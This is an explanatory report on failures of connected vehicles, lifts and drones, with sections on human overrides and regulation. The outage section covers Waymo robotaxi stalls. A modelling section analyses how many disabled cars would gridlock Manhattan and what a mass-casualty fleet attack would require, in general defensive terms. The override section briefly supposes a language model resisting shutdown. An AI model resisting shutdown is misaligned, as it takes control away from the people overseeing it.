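During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data cited by city officials, and people had to move more than 60 cars by hand (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). At 5.46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire (Mass Transit's *CA*, 2026). In at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes before they reached the company (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco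 over past failures*).

The people at greatest risk in such an outage may be far from the cars. A passenger in a stopped robotaxi is fairly safe, but the car may be blocking a fire engine on its way to someone in a burning building several streets away.

Stopped cars can also hold up others that are working. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so particular cars might have to move first. This order is difficult to coordinate if remote staff and software handle each car separately.

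Waymo responded by sending its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This change addressed only power cuts. Seven months later, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, the mayor asked California for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)).

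### A bad update, a bus and 7,000 vacuum cleaners

Private cars can fail together too. In October 2025, Jeep sent a faulty over-the-air update to some of its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Owners reported that their cars lost drive power on the road, in some cases at motorway speed. Jeep withdrew the update and sent out a fix. A driver whose car loses power can usually steer and brake, unlike Baidu's passengers, but the car is still an obstacle in fast traffic.

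The same year, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. Yutong had remote access to the bus for updates and diagnostics, including to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but could not drive it remotely. The test did not show that Yutong had ever misused this access. A Dutch-built bus in the same test could not receive over-the-air updates, so nobody could have disabled it that way.

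A man accidentally gained control of about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners in 24 countries without needing an update or a manufacturer's access. He had used an AI coding tool to work out how his DJI Romo communicated with DJI's servers, which then accepted his credentials for the other vacuums too. All of them relied on the same faulty permission check, which DJI has since repaired. A slow vacuum cleaner can do little physical harm beyond tripping someone, but its camera can show a stranger the inside of a home.

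Vibration corrupted the stray Durham drone's own position estimate, and the other 539 drones were unaffected. False satellite signals, by contrast, could have shifted the whole formation.

### How many stalled cars would block Manhattan?

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) uses a mathematical model to estimate how many cars an attacker would have to disable to break up Manhattan's street network. In its traffic simulation, randomly chosen cars stop and the others try to drive round them.

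Stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block a road when they are too close together for another car to weave between them. The researchers set the threshold at 14 metres, twice the space a car occupies in dense traffic. On a two-lane road 1 km long, two stopped cars at random positions in different lanes have a 2.8% chance of being that close. Six stopped cars in each lane make 36 pairs of cars in different lanes, so the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is about 1 − (1 − 0.028)³⁶, or 64%.

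The general formula is

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(n−1) × (2 − s/L)^(n−1)]^((L × d)^n)

where s is the 14-metre distance, L is the length of the road, n is the number of lanes and d is the number of stopped cars per unit length of each lane. Extra lanes help considerably. With the same six cars per lane, a three-lane road has only about a 15% chance of being blocked. The formula closely matched the simulations, and it also worked when the researchers applied it to recorded positions of real cars.

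They then used it to decide at random which of Manhattan's streets were blocked. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the network broke into separate pieces, leaving many junctions with no route to a hospital or fire station. That density is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30% of those present in medium traffic. With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars, more than 95% of the street network stayed open. Even then, over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park were blocked in one simulation.

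Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that disabling every vehicle from one of these makers at rush hour would have more than a 40% chance of breaking up the road network. Disabling the vehicles of two makers would raise the chance to more than 95%.

These figures come from a model and are not a forecast. To produce them in reality, an attacker would have to reach all of a maker's cars at once, including old ones without a connection and new ones with different software. The model shows the streets just after the cars stop, before anyone pushes or tows them away. It also leaves out the queues that would build up behind the stopped cars and make the disruption worse.

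The model also assumes that cars stop at random places along a street. In San Francisco, many stopped at junctions, where one car can obstruct two streets. Fewer cars might therefore cause serious disruption if a power cut or confusing signals stopped them. Still, the roughly 100 cars in Wuhan were far below the model's threshold for a city-wide breakdown, and Waymo's 4,000 cars are spread over 15 cities. A large carmaker's connected cars could more plausibly cause city-wide gridlock than any robotaxi fleet in 2026.

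### What mass casualties would require

Gridlock can delay an ambulance, but a mass-casualty attack would need many machines to do something dangerous in a short time. Of 100,000 connected cars of one model, perhaps 5%, or 5,000, are moving at any moment, because most cars are parked most of the time.

If a command stopped those 5,000 cars, the Wuhan incident suggests, as a rough guide, that up to about 150 people would be hurt. No injuries were reported among the roughly 100 cars that stopped there, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 injuries per 100 cars. The real number could be far lower, or higher if more of the cars were on fast roads. If the command instead disabled the brakes or turned the steering wheel sharply, and one moving car in twenty killed someone, 250 people would die. The one-in-twenty rate is only an assumption, but the number of deaths would depend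 heavily on which controls the attacker could reach.

Such an attack would need the same weakness in every car, access to the brakes or steering, and a channel to the whole fleet. It would also have to work within a few minutes, because once the first cars crashed, the maker could shut down its server and other drivers could pull over.

No publicly known break-in has met all these conditions. The server flaws that Shah and Curry found gave access to many cars, but not to their brakes or steering. The Nissan Leaf researchers reached the steering, but through a short-range Bluetooth connection. The 2015 Jeep attack came closest, because outsiders could reach many vehicles through one wireless carrier. However, the car's own speed check limited what they could do, and the carrier could block their access.

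A malicious update could remove some of these limits, but an intruder would need the maker's signing key or control of the process that uses it. Cars also install updates at different times over days or weeks, usually while parked, so the malicious software would have to go unnoticed for that long. This gives defenders much more time than a live command does. But shutting down the server might not stop software already installed in the cars.

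For other devices, the harm grows with the length of the outage. Suppose a shared fault stopped 10,000 lifts, and one in ten had people inside. Fifty technicians who needed half an hour for each rescue would take ten hours to free everyone. Most of the passengers would be unhurt, but a few might need medicine or an ambulance before then. Connected heating that failed in a cold spell would also become dangerous over hours or days, mainly for old or ill people.

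Mass casualties are therefore possible in principle, but the recorded failures are much less severe. Nearly all of them stopped machines or gave the wrong person control of them. The more immediate danger is a widespread stoppage during a fire, storm or earthquake.

### Containing a shared failure

Makers can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages. Suppose an update cuts the power in 1 car in 200 on its first day. If 100,000 cars receive it at once, about 500 lose power. If the maker starts with 1,000 cars, about five lose power, and the maker can stop the release. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers worldwide, and by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages.

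Staging is much worse at catching rare faults. If a fault affects 1 car in 10,000 each day, a first group of 1,000 cars would have to run for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of revealing it. A wait that long is hard to justify when the update fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using. Waymo was under similar pressure after one of its cars drove into floodwater, and it updated its whole fleet the same day.

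Limiting each credential to one device would have prevented the Romo incident. To enforce this, the server has to check that a credential is genuine and that it belongs to the vacuum receiving the command. This doesn't help if an intruder takes over the server, because the server has a legitimate reason to contact every device. For that case, a carmaker can limit how many cars may receive a stop or unlock command per minute unless a second employee approves more. The limit has to run on a different system, or the same intruder could remove it.

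A device should also keep working safely when it can't reach its server. This is simple for a thermostat or a lift, because its own controller can run it. A chlorine detector beside a swimming pool should sound its own siren without depending on a cloud service.

Stopping safely is harder for a robotaxi. Zhu told Wang that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) describes a draft Chinese standard, completed in June. It would require any car that loses its connection to make a safe stop using its own equipment. Remote staff could assist, but the driving system could not rely on them to drive. The standard would matter most on roads such as Wuhan's elevated ring road.

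Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars in San Francisco could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring a connection. Missy Cummings, in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), calls for backup remote operations that would still work in a catastrophic failure. The two ideas are compatible, because a car that can park itself sends fewer requests for help, which leaves staff free for the cars that can't.

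Buying from several suppliers limits how far one failure can spread. Vivek and colleagues calculated that if 20 separate networks each served 5% of a city's connected vehicles, an attack on one network would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city's streets into disconnected areas. With more suppliers, though, failures are more frequent. If each of 20 suppliers has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 18%, compared with 1% for a single supplier. But each failure affects only a twentieth of the devices, so rescuers and repair staff can handle it more easily.

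Using several suppliers gives less protection if their products share software or a network. OpenSynergy's flawed Bluetooth software was in cars from several makers, and a city with five brands of bus could lose contact with all its buses if they used the same mobile network.

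## Whether the person at the controls can take over

A person can take over from a machine only if they notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, and have a control that still works and enough time to use it. The driver of the hacked Jeep knew he had to stop, but his brake pedal did nothing. The pilot of the police drone in West Bridgford had about nine seconds between the first warning and the instruction to make a forced landing. The robotaxi passengers in Wuhan had plenty of time but no way to drive the cars out of the traffic.

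### Ten seconds on a motorway

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car on a motorway at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else. When such a system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least 10 seconds before it begins stopping the car. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping the car immediately.

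A car at 110 km/h travels about 306 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, it needs another 117 metres to stop.

The car's sensors often cannot detect a hazard 10 seconds ahead. At 110 km/h, the regulation requires them to detect other road users at 110 metres, which the car covers in 3.6 seconds. If a lorry has just shed its load, a 10-second warning is impossible, so the car has to brake without waiting for the driver. Braking at 5 m/s², it would stop in 93 metres. The 10 seconds are more useful for events that the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway.

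*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over. It measures takeover time from the warning to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

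An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* reports a mean takeover time of 3.98 seconds and a slowest time of 16.30 seconds. Liang and colleagues note that such data usually have a long tail of slow responses. If the times in the gender study follow a lognormal curve, which has such a tail, about 1 takeover in 15 would last more than 7 seconds and about 1 in 95 more than 10.

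| Time | What it represents | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | Average takeover in the earlier analysis | 83 m |
| 3.98 s | Average takeover in the gender study | 122 m |
| 7 s | Warning time that many experiments use | 214 m |
| 10 s | Minimum wait under Regulation 157 | 306 m |
| 16.30 s | Slowest takeover in the gender study | 498 m |

Drivers also need time after they first touch the controls, because they still have to steady the car and avoid whatever caused the warning. Liang and colleagues compared the warning times that researchers recommend with measured takeover times. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning times left them another 6 seconds.

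A longer warning helps drivers in some ways but not others. In earlier experiments summarised in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning and most safely with 7, but understood the situation best with 16 to 30. If the warning comes very early, drivers may see no danger and dismiss it as a false alarm.

Some cars give almost no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars drifted out of their lanes. One warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before, which is about a fifth of the average takeover time.

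### Why supervisors stop paying attention

A driver who supervises the software is supposed to notice its mistakes without a warning. McWilliams and Ward (2021) explain in *Underload on the Road* that this is difficult because motorway driving is monotonous and partial automation leaves the driver with very little to do. Drivers in these conditions become less vigilant and respond less well to danger.

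In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT published a study of 20 drivers who used driver-assistance systems for a month. Drivers whose cars could control both steering and speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement from driving at the end of the month as at the beginning.

*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* reports on 30 drivers who each drove a partially automated car for six to eight weeks. They used the automation more than 70% of the time, except on one day a week when the researchers told them to drive without it. The results on fatigue, fidgeting and other activities at the wheel supported some earlier findings and challenged others. Automation therefore may not reduce every driver's attention to the same degree.

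Better software can make the supervisor's job harder. Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once every 5,000 km, and the driver fails to do so 1 time in 50. An error then goes uncorrected about once every 250,000 km. If an update makes the software ten times as reliable, the driver needs to intervene only once every 50,000 km. But if the driver relaxes and fails to intervene 1 time in 5, uncorrected errors are as frequent as before.

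Carmakers use cameras to check that drivers are paying attention. Regulation 157 requires the car to treat a driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movements, within the last 30 seconds. The car must then warn the driver and, if nothing changes within 15 seconds, demand that the driver take over. Including the 10-second wait after that demand, a car at 110 km/h could travel about 1.7 km with a sleeping driver before it began to stop. The system would still be driving during that time, whereas a supervised system might need the driver at any moment.

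Some drivers fall asleep when they should be supervising the car. *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı* describes a letter from the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi about 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. The videos can't show how common this is. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that some Teslas display when they detect drowsiness. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái* explains that the message tells drivers to stay focused while using Full Self-Driving, and that Krishnamoorthi fears tired drivers will take it as a suggestion to switch the system on.

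### Not knowing which mode is active

A person can be alert and still be wrong about what the automation is doing. In July 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 believed the autothrottle was maintaining their speed on the approach to San Francisco. It had entered a mode that did not maintain speed, and the plane slowed until it hit a seawall short of the runway, killing three people.

Drivers can be mistaken about which functions they have switched off. Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, combines cruise control with a steering function called Autosteer. In many Teslas, a driver who turned the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but left cruise control running. Because the car kept its speed, the driver might not realise that Autosteer was off.

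Regulation 157 is meant to prevent this confusion. When the driver switches off the automated system, the car must not automatically change to another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. It must also signal clearly that the system is off.

### The Tesla investigations

NHTSA finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 and identified 467 relevant crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. In the other 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.

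Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings and checks on the driver. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 because crashes had continued after the update. In many of the 467 Autopilot crashes, the driver supervising the car had time to act but failed to. The crash count alone doesn't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, since that would require comparable mileage.

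NHTSA's investigation *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes involving Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, including one that killed a person in November 2023. Glare or airborne particles such as dust had impaired the cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver too late, immediately before impact.

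Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, and its own analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Because of gaps in Tesla's data, NHTSA may not have heard of every such crash. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. It is examining whether the software can alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond" (Strong, *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*). The case now covers more than 3 million cars (E&E News, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*).

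A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) gives the initial figures as 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

Software can't warn the driver that it has misread a traffic light if it hasn't detected the mistake, so the driver must notice the error from the car's movement. A Tesla approaching a red light at 50 km/h would have to start braking 32 metres before the line to stop gently, at 3 m/s², or 12 metres before it in an emergency stop, at 8 m/s². A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore has 20 metres, or about 1.4 seconds, to realise that it won't and press the pedal. An alert driver might manage this, but one whose mind had wandered would probably enter the junction.

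A driver's account may not settle whether the software was in control. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Harris County, Texas, and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told deputies he had been using automated driving assistance.

Drivers' confidence in the software also depends on what its maker tells them. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that Tesla has used misleading safety statistics to promote Full Self-Driving, and that these may affect how people use it.

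### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most fully investigated case of automation working against its operators is that of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control program MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) used fixed rules, not AI. The plane's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

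The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. During Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, the sensor in use was wrong by about 21 degrees, so MCAS pushed the nose down during a normal climb. The pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they released the switch. They countered it more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

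The pilots could tell that something was wrong because the control column was shaking and their speed and altitude readings conflicted, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. The day before, a different crew had flown the same plane with the same fault. They used two cut-out switches to disconnect the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely.

Boeing and the US aviation regulator then told pilots to use those switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, who had been warned about MCAS, did so, but the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They apparently reconnected the motor to get help, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed about six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

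Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. A US House committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Pilots also train for its failure in a simulator. Most of these changes limit what the automation can do wrong, so pilots have less to correct.

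### Stop buttons, battery disconnects and door releases

An emergency stop on a factory machine is a red button that stays down until someone resets it. Its circuit does not depend on the program that runs the machine. Some machines cut the power immediately, while others brake first and then cut it. Braking first is better for a robot arm that might otherwise drop something heavy.

People need to know how a stop control works before they have to use it. In August 2009, a floor mat trapped the accelerator of a Lexus near San Diego, and the car crashed, killing four people. The start button could also switch off the engine, but while the car was moving, it had to be held down for three seconds. The driver had borrowed the car from a dealer and may not have known how the button worked.

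Electric cars have a disconnect that lets rescuers isolate the high-voltage battery after a crash. It doesn't help a driver at 110 km/h, who usually can't reach it and still needs power for the steering. Pulling the plug or switching off the circuit stops most home appliances. A smart lock should also have a key or an inside handle that works without power.

A car's electric doors can fail even when its main battery is full, because a separate low-voltage battery usually powers the latches. In September 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 174,000 Tesla Model Ys from 2021 after owners reported that the outside handles had stopped working. In four cases, parents had to break a window to reach a child. A mechanical release inside the car does not help if the only occupant is too young to use it.

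The inside release can also be hard to find. In December 2025, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about roughly 179,000 Model 3s from 2022, whose inside release the petitioner described as hidden and unlabelled. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation* notes that door handles were still among the agency's open Tesla cases when it upgraded the visibility investigation in March 2026.

From January 2027, a mandatory Chinese standard requires new car models to have mechanical releases on both the inside and the outside of each side door. Makers have until 2029 to change models that were already approved. The outside release matters after a crash because the people in the car may be unconscious.

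### What a robotaxi passenger or remote assistant can do

A Waymo passenger can ask the car to pull over or contact remote staff through a screen. Jalopnik's *Waymo Riders Are Falling Asleep, Finding Trash, Giving Birth* reports that Zoox passengers have emergency call buttons overhead, on the screen and in the app. None of these controls lets the passenger brake or steer. Tesla's Cybercab has no pedals, so a passenger who noticed it speeding past a school would also have to ask for help. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* reports that in October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed school-zone speed limits.

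Remote assistants can talk to passengers, watch them through the cabin cameras and call the emergency services, but they cannot physically wake them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a Waymo passenger who slept for nearly an hour after a six-minute trip ended, until firefighters opened the door. Austin recorded 99 911 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there. Only about 3% led to a hospital trip, but ambulance crews have to treat an unresponsive passenger as a possible heart attack.

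Waymo's assistants mostly answer queries from the car's software, which continues to drive. In a case that became widely known in early 2025, a Waymo circled a car park in Arizona with a passenger inside while a support agent tried to end the loop.

Letting remote assistants steer would solve some of these problems but create others. If the video reached them half a second late, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 metres before they saw a hazard appear, and they would still need time to react. Remote steering is therefore better suited to moving a stopped car slowly out of the way than to preventing a crash. It might also let an intruder with an assistant's credentials drive the car.

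Rescuers also need a way to take over. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in a Phoenix suburb, told the Los Angeles Times that he wants every company to use the same procedure for immobilising a car, opening its doors and reaching its remote staff. Crews may now have to work out which procedure applies while someone inside needs treatment.

### Should everything have an override?

The argument for a human override on every device is that nobody can foresee every software error. A hard-wired stop works whether the problem comes from a bug, an intruder or a language model that resists shutdown. The Lion Air plane survived its earlier flight because its crew could disconnect the motor.

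Critics of universal overrides reply that people make mistakes too, and often act too late. They can point to the 111 Autopilot crashes that followed an accidental switch-off. Passengers might also press a stop button as a joke or in a panic, and leave the car standing in a motorway lane. Regulation 157 addresses this objection by requiring protection against accidental switch-off and letting the car suppress driver input that would cause an imminent collision. US regulators have gone further and proposed ending the requirement for manual brake pedals in self-driving cars, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026).

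The answer depends mainly on whether stopping is safe and whether the person has the skill and time to do anything else.

| Device | Override that is worth having | Override that could make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Household appliance or robot | A switch that cuts power to the moving parts | Cutting power to an arm that is supporting a person |
| Lift | An alarm and phone on separate power, and a manual release for trained rescuers | A way for passengers to open the doors between floors |
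| Drone | Manual control, and a separate way to end the flight over empty ground | An instant motor cut-off over a crowd |
| Robotaxi | A request to pull over, and mechanical door releases | A passenger control that stops the car instantly in fast traffic |
| Car with a driver | Brakes and steering that work whatever the software commands | A control that is easy to switch off by accident |

Supporters of overrides are therefore right about most household devices and factory-style robots, where a stop button is simple and stopping usually does little harm. Critics are largely right about moving lifts and robotaxis, because passengers lack the training and information to control them. Passengers in both still need a way to get out once the machine has stopped and it is safe to leave.

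Supervised cars need the override, but their makers can't count on the driver to use it in time. A steering wheel and a brake pedal help when the software fails slowly or the driver spots the danger early, but they are much less useful when the driver has 1.4 seconds to realise that the car isn't going to stop. To protect against errors of that kind, makers have to add a second system that can brake without waiting for the driver, or limit the software to roads where it very rarely makes them.

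## Legal duties before sale and during use

In Europe, an independent body has to examine a new model of car or lift before anyone can sell it. American carmakers certify their own cars, and the government steps in if a defect appears later. Both approaches suit machines that change little after they leave the factory. They work less well when a carmaker can replace a car's driving software overnight, or when a building owner can add a language model to a lift from 2005.

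### Hacking and updates in cars

Two UN regulations deal with car hacking and software updates. The EU has applied them to new models since July 2022 and to every new car since July 2024. Carmakers must comply, and a national approval authority checks that they do.

Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, requires a carmaker to show that it has a system for finding and handling risks throughout a car's life, and that it has assessed and reduced the risks to each model. The carmaker must consider threats including attacks on its own servers, like the one Shah and Curry demonstrated. After sale, it must keep watching for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. It must deal with new threats within "a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation gives no number of days. Volkswagen's 18 months look slow by that standard, although the company sold many ID.4s before the rule applied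 to them.

Regulation 156 covers software updates. The maker must protect each update against tampering, tell the owner about it, and check beforehand whether it affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the maker may need a new approval. A car whose over-the-air update fails must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. This rule helps when an update doesn't install properly, but Jeep's faulty Wrangler update in 2025 seems to have installed normally and cut the power later. The United States applies neither regulation.

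### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully self-driving cars. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) calls it the first internationally harmonised framework for such systems.

The regulation was not yet in force in December. UN News (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026) and electrive (*UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026) expected it to take effect in about a month. But under the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the text becomes law at the end of January 2027, probably as Regulation 185. The agreement has 62 parties, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 would have to object to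 block the regulation. That is unlikely, because the countries that voted in June were unanimous.

According to UN News, the manufacturer of a self-driving car must have an audited safety management system, evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and equipment that records safety data. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Once it is on the road, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its performance and report the results.

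GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on this monitoring and on a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. This approach suits the changing public roads that Koopman describes, but it depends heavily on whether the approval authority has the expertise to find the weak point in a manufacturer's argument. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the start of an evolving framework and not as proof that the technology works.

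An approval allows the manufacturer to sell the car in the other countries that apply the regulation. Each country's traffic law determines whether and where the car may carry people without a driver. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

The United States, Canada and China adopted the same text under a separate agreement that does not require countries to accept each other's approvals. The Chinese representative told the UN working party that China's own regulation would add more detailed provisions.

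The new regulation does not cover systems that a driver has to supervise. In Europe, software such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) comes under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) instead. Regulation No 171 has been in force since September 2024 and requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention.

### Recalls, crash reports and bans in the United States

No federal standard specifies how well driving software must drive, so the main controls apply after sale. A maker that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA and must then repair the cars free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall. Rental companies may not hire out unrepaired recalled cars, but private owners don't have to get theirs repaired, which helps explain why the 2015 Jeep recall was slow.

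NHTSA also orders companies to report crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was running at the time of impact or in the 30 seconds before it. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes. For driverless cars, they must also send monthly reports of minor crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage. The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it does not cover a test driver who hurts their back when a car brakes for no reason. Such injuries became known through workplace-safety records.

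States control who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California used this power in November when it barred Waymo from freeways.

Congress has debated a national law on self-driving cars for years. The SELF DRIVE Act, which came before the House in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. It would also let a maker sell up to 90,000 cars a year that don't meet rules written for human drivers, such as the requirement for a brake pedal. The current limit is 2,500. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

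A separate US Commerce Department rule bars carmakers from selling cars in the United States with connection or self-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. A similar ban on connection hardware starts with the 2030 model year. The rule is meant to prevent a foreign government from using a supplier to spy on cars or disable them. It applies only to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not cover a city bus like the Yutong one that Ruter tested in Oslo. It also does not address flaws in American or European software, such as those that allowed the Jeep hack and led to Waymo's recalls.

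### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, allows the government to authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching it. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver. A named company, normally the carmaker or software developer, must ensure that the car still meets these requirements after every update. If nobody in the car is responsible for it, the company that runs the service also needs a licence.

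Most of these duties don't apply yet, because ministers still have to write the detailed regulations. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply for permits to run pilot taxi and bus services.

### Lifts

The EU's Lifts Directive, whose current version has applied since April 2016, places the main duty on the installer, the company that takes responsibility for the finished lift. The installer must meet essential safety requirements and have an independent body assess either the lift or the company's quality system. If the installer follows a recognised standard such as EN 81-20, the lift is presumed to comply.

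Makers of certain lift safety components need a separate certificate for each type. These components include door locks, overspeed governors, buffers and safety circuits that contain electronics. The software-controlled safety gear that Major describes therefore needs its own independent check, but the program that decides which floor to visit next doesn't need one.

The directive covers a lift until it enters service, and national law then sets the owner's duties. In Britain, a competent person has to examine a workplace passenger lift every six months. Since 2023, owners in Germany have had to consider cyber threats to safety-related controls, and the inspector checks whether they have.

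The United States and Canada share a safety code for lifts, A17.1/B44, which covers design, installation, alterations, maintenance and testing. It has legal force only where a state, province or city adopts it, and these jurisdictions use different editions. Owners need a written maintenance programme. For a lift with ropes, the code typically requires yearly tests, plus a full-load test of the brake and safety gear every five years.

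A full-load lift test could reveal a rusty governor like the one that failed at King's Road in Hong Kong, but not a remote-monitoring unit that still has its factory password. ISO 8102-20 covers that problem, but compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### Drones

In the EU, someone flying a small drone under the basic "open" rules has to keep it in sight and below 120 metres. Flying beyond sight usually requires authorisation from the national aviation authority. To apply, the operator, which can be a company, has to assess how many people are beneath the route, what other aircraft might be nearby, and how reliable the drone is. For a few common kinds of flight, the operator can file a declaration instead.

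US rules for small drones require the pilot to keep the drone in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The FAA considered applications one by one, which made large delivery networks hard to build. In August 2025 it proposed replacing individual waivers with standard permits and certificates, which would shift some responsibility from individual pilots to companies.

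Both the EU and the United States require most drones to broadcast an identification number and their position. American pilots have had to comply since September 2023, with a grace period until March 2024, and the main EU duty has applied since January 2024. This remote identification helps police find the person responsible for a drone over an airport, but it does not help anyone regain control of the drone. Because the drone broadcasts the position it has calculated, false satellite signals may also cause it to report the wrong place.

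The United States limits foreign-made drones through radio approval. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made models and key components, citing national security. Owners may keep using their drones, and shops may sell models that the commission had already approved. In January 2026 the commission exempted some products until 1 January 2027. A ban on new models addresses the fear of foreign control, but it could make drones less safe if owners keep ageing ones for longer.

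### The Cyber Resilience Act

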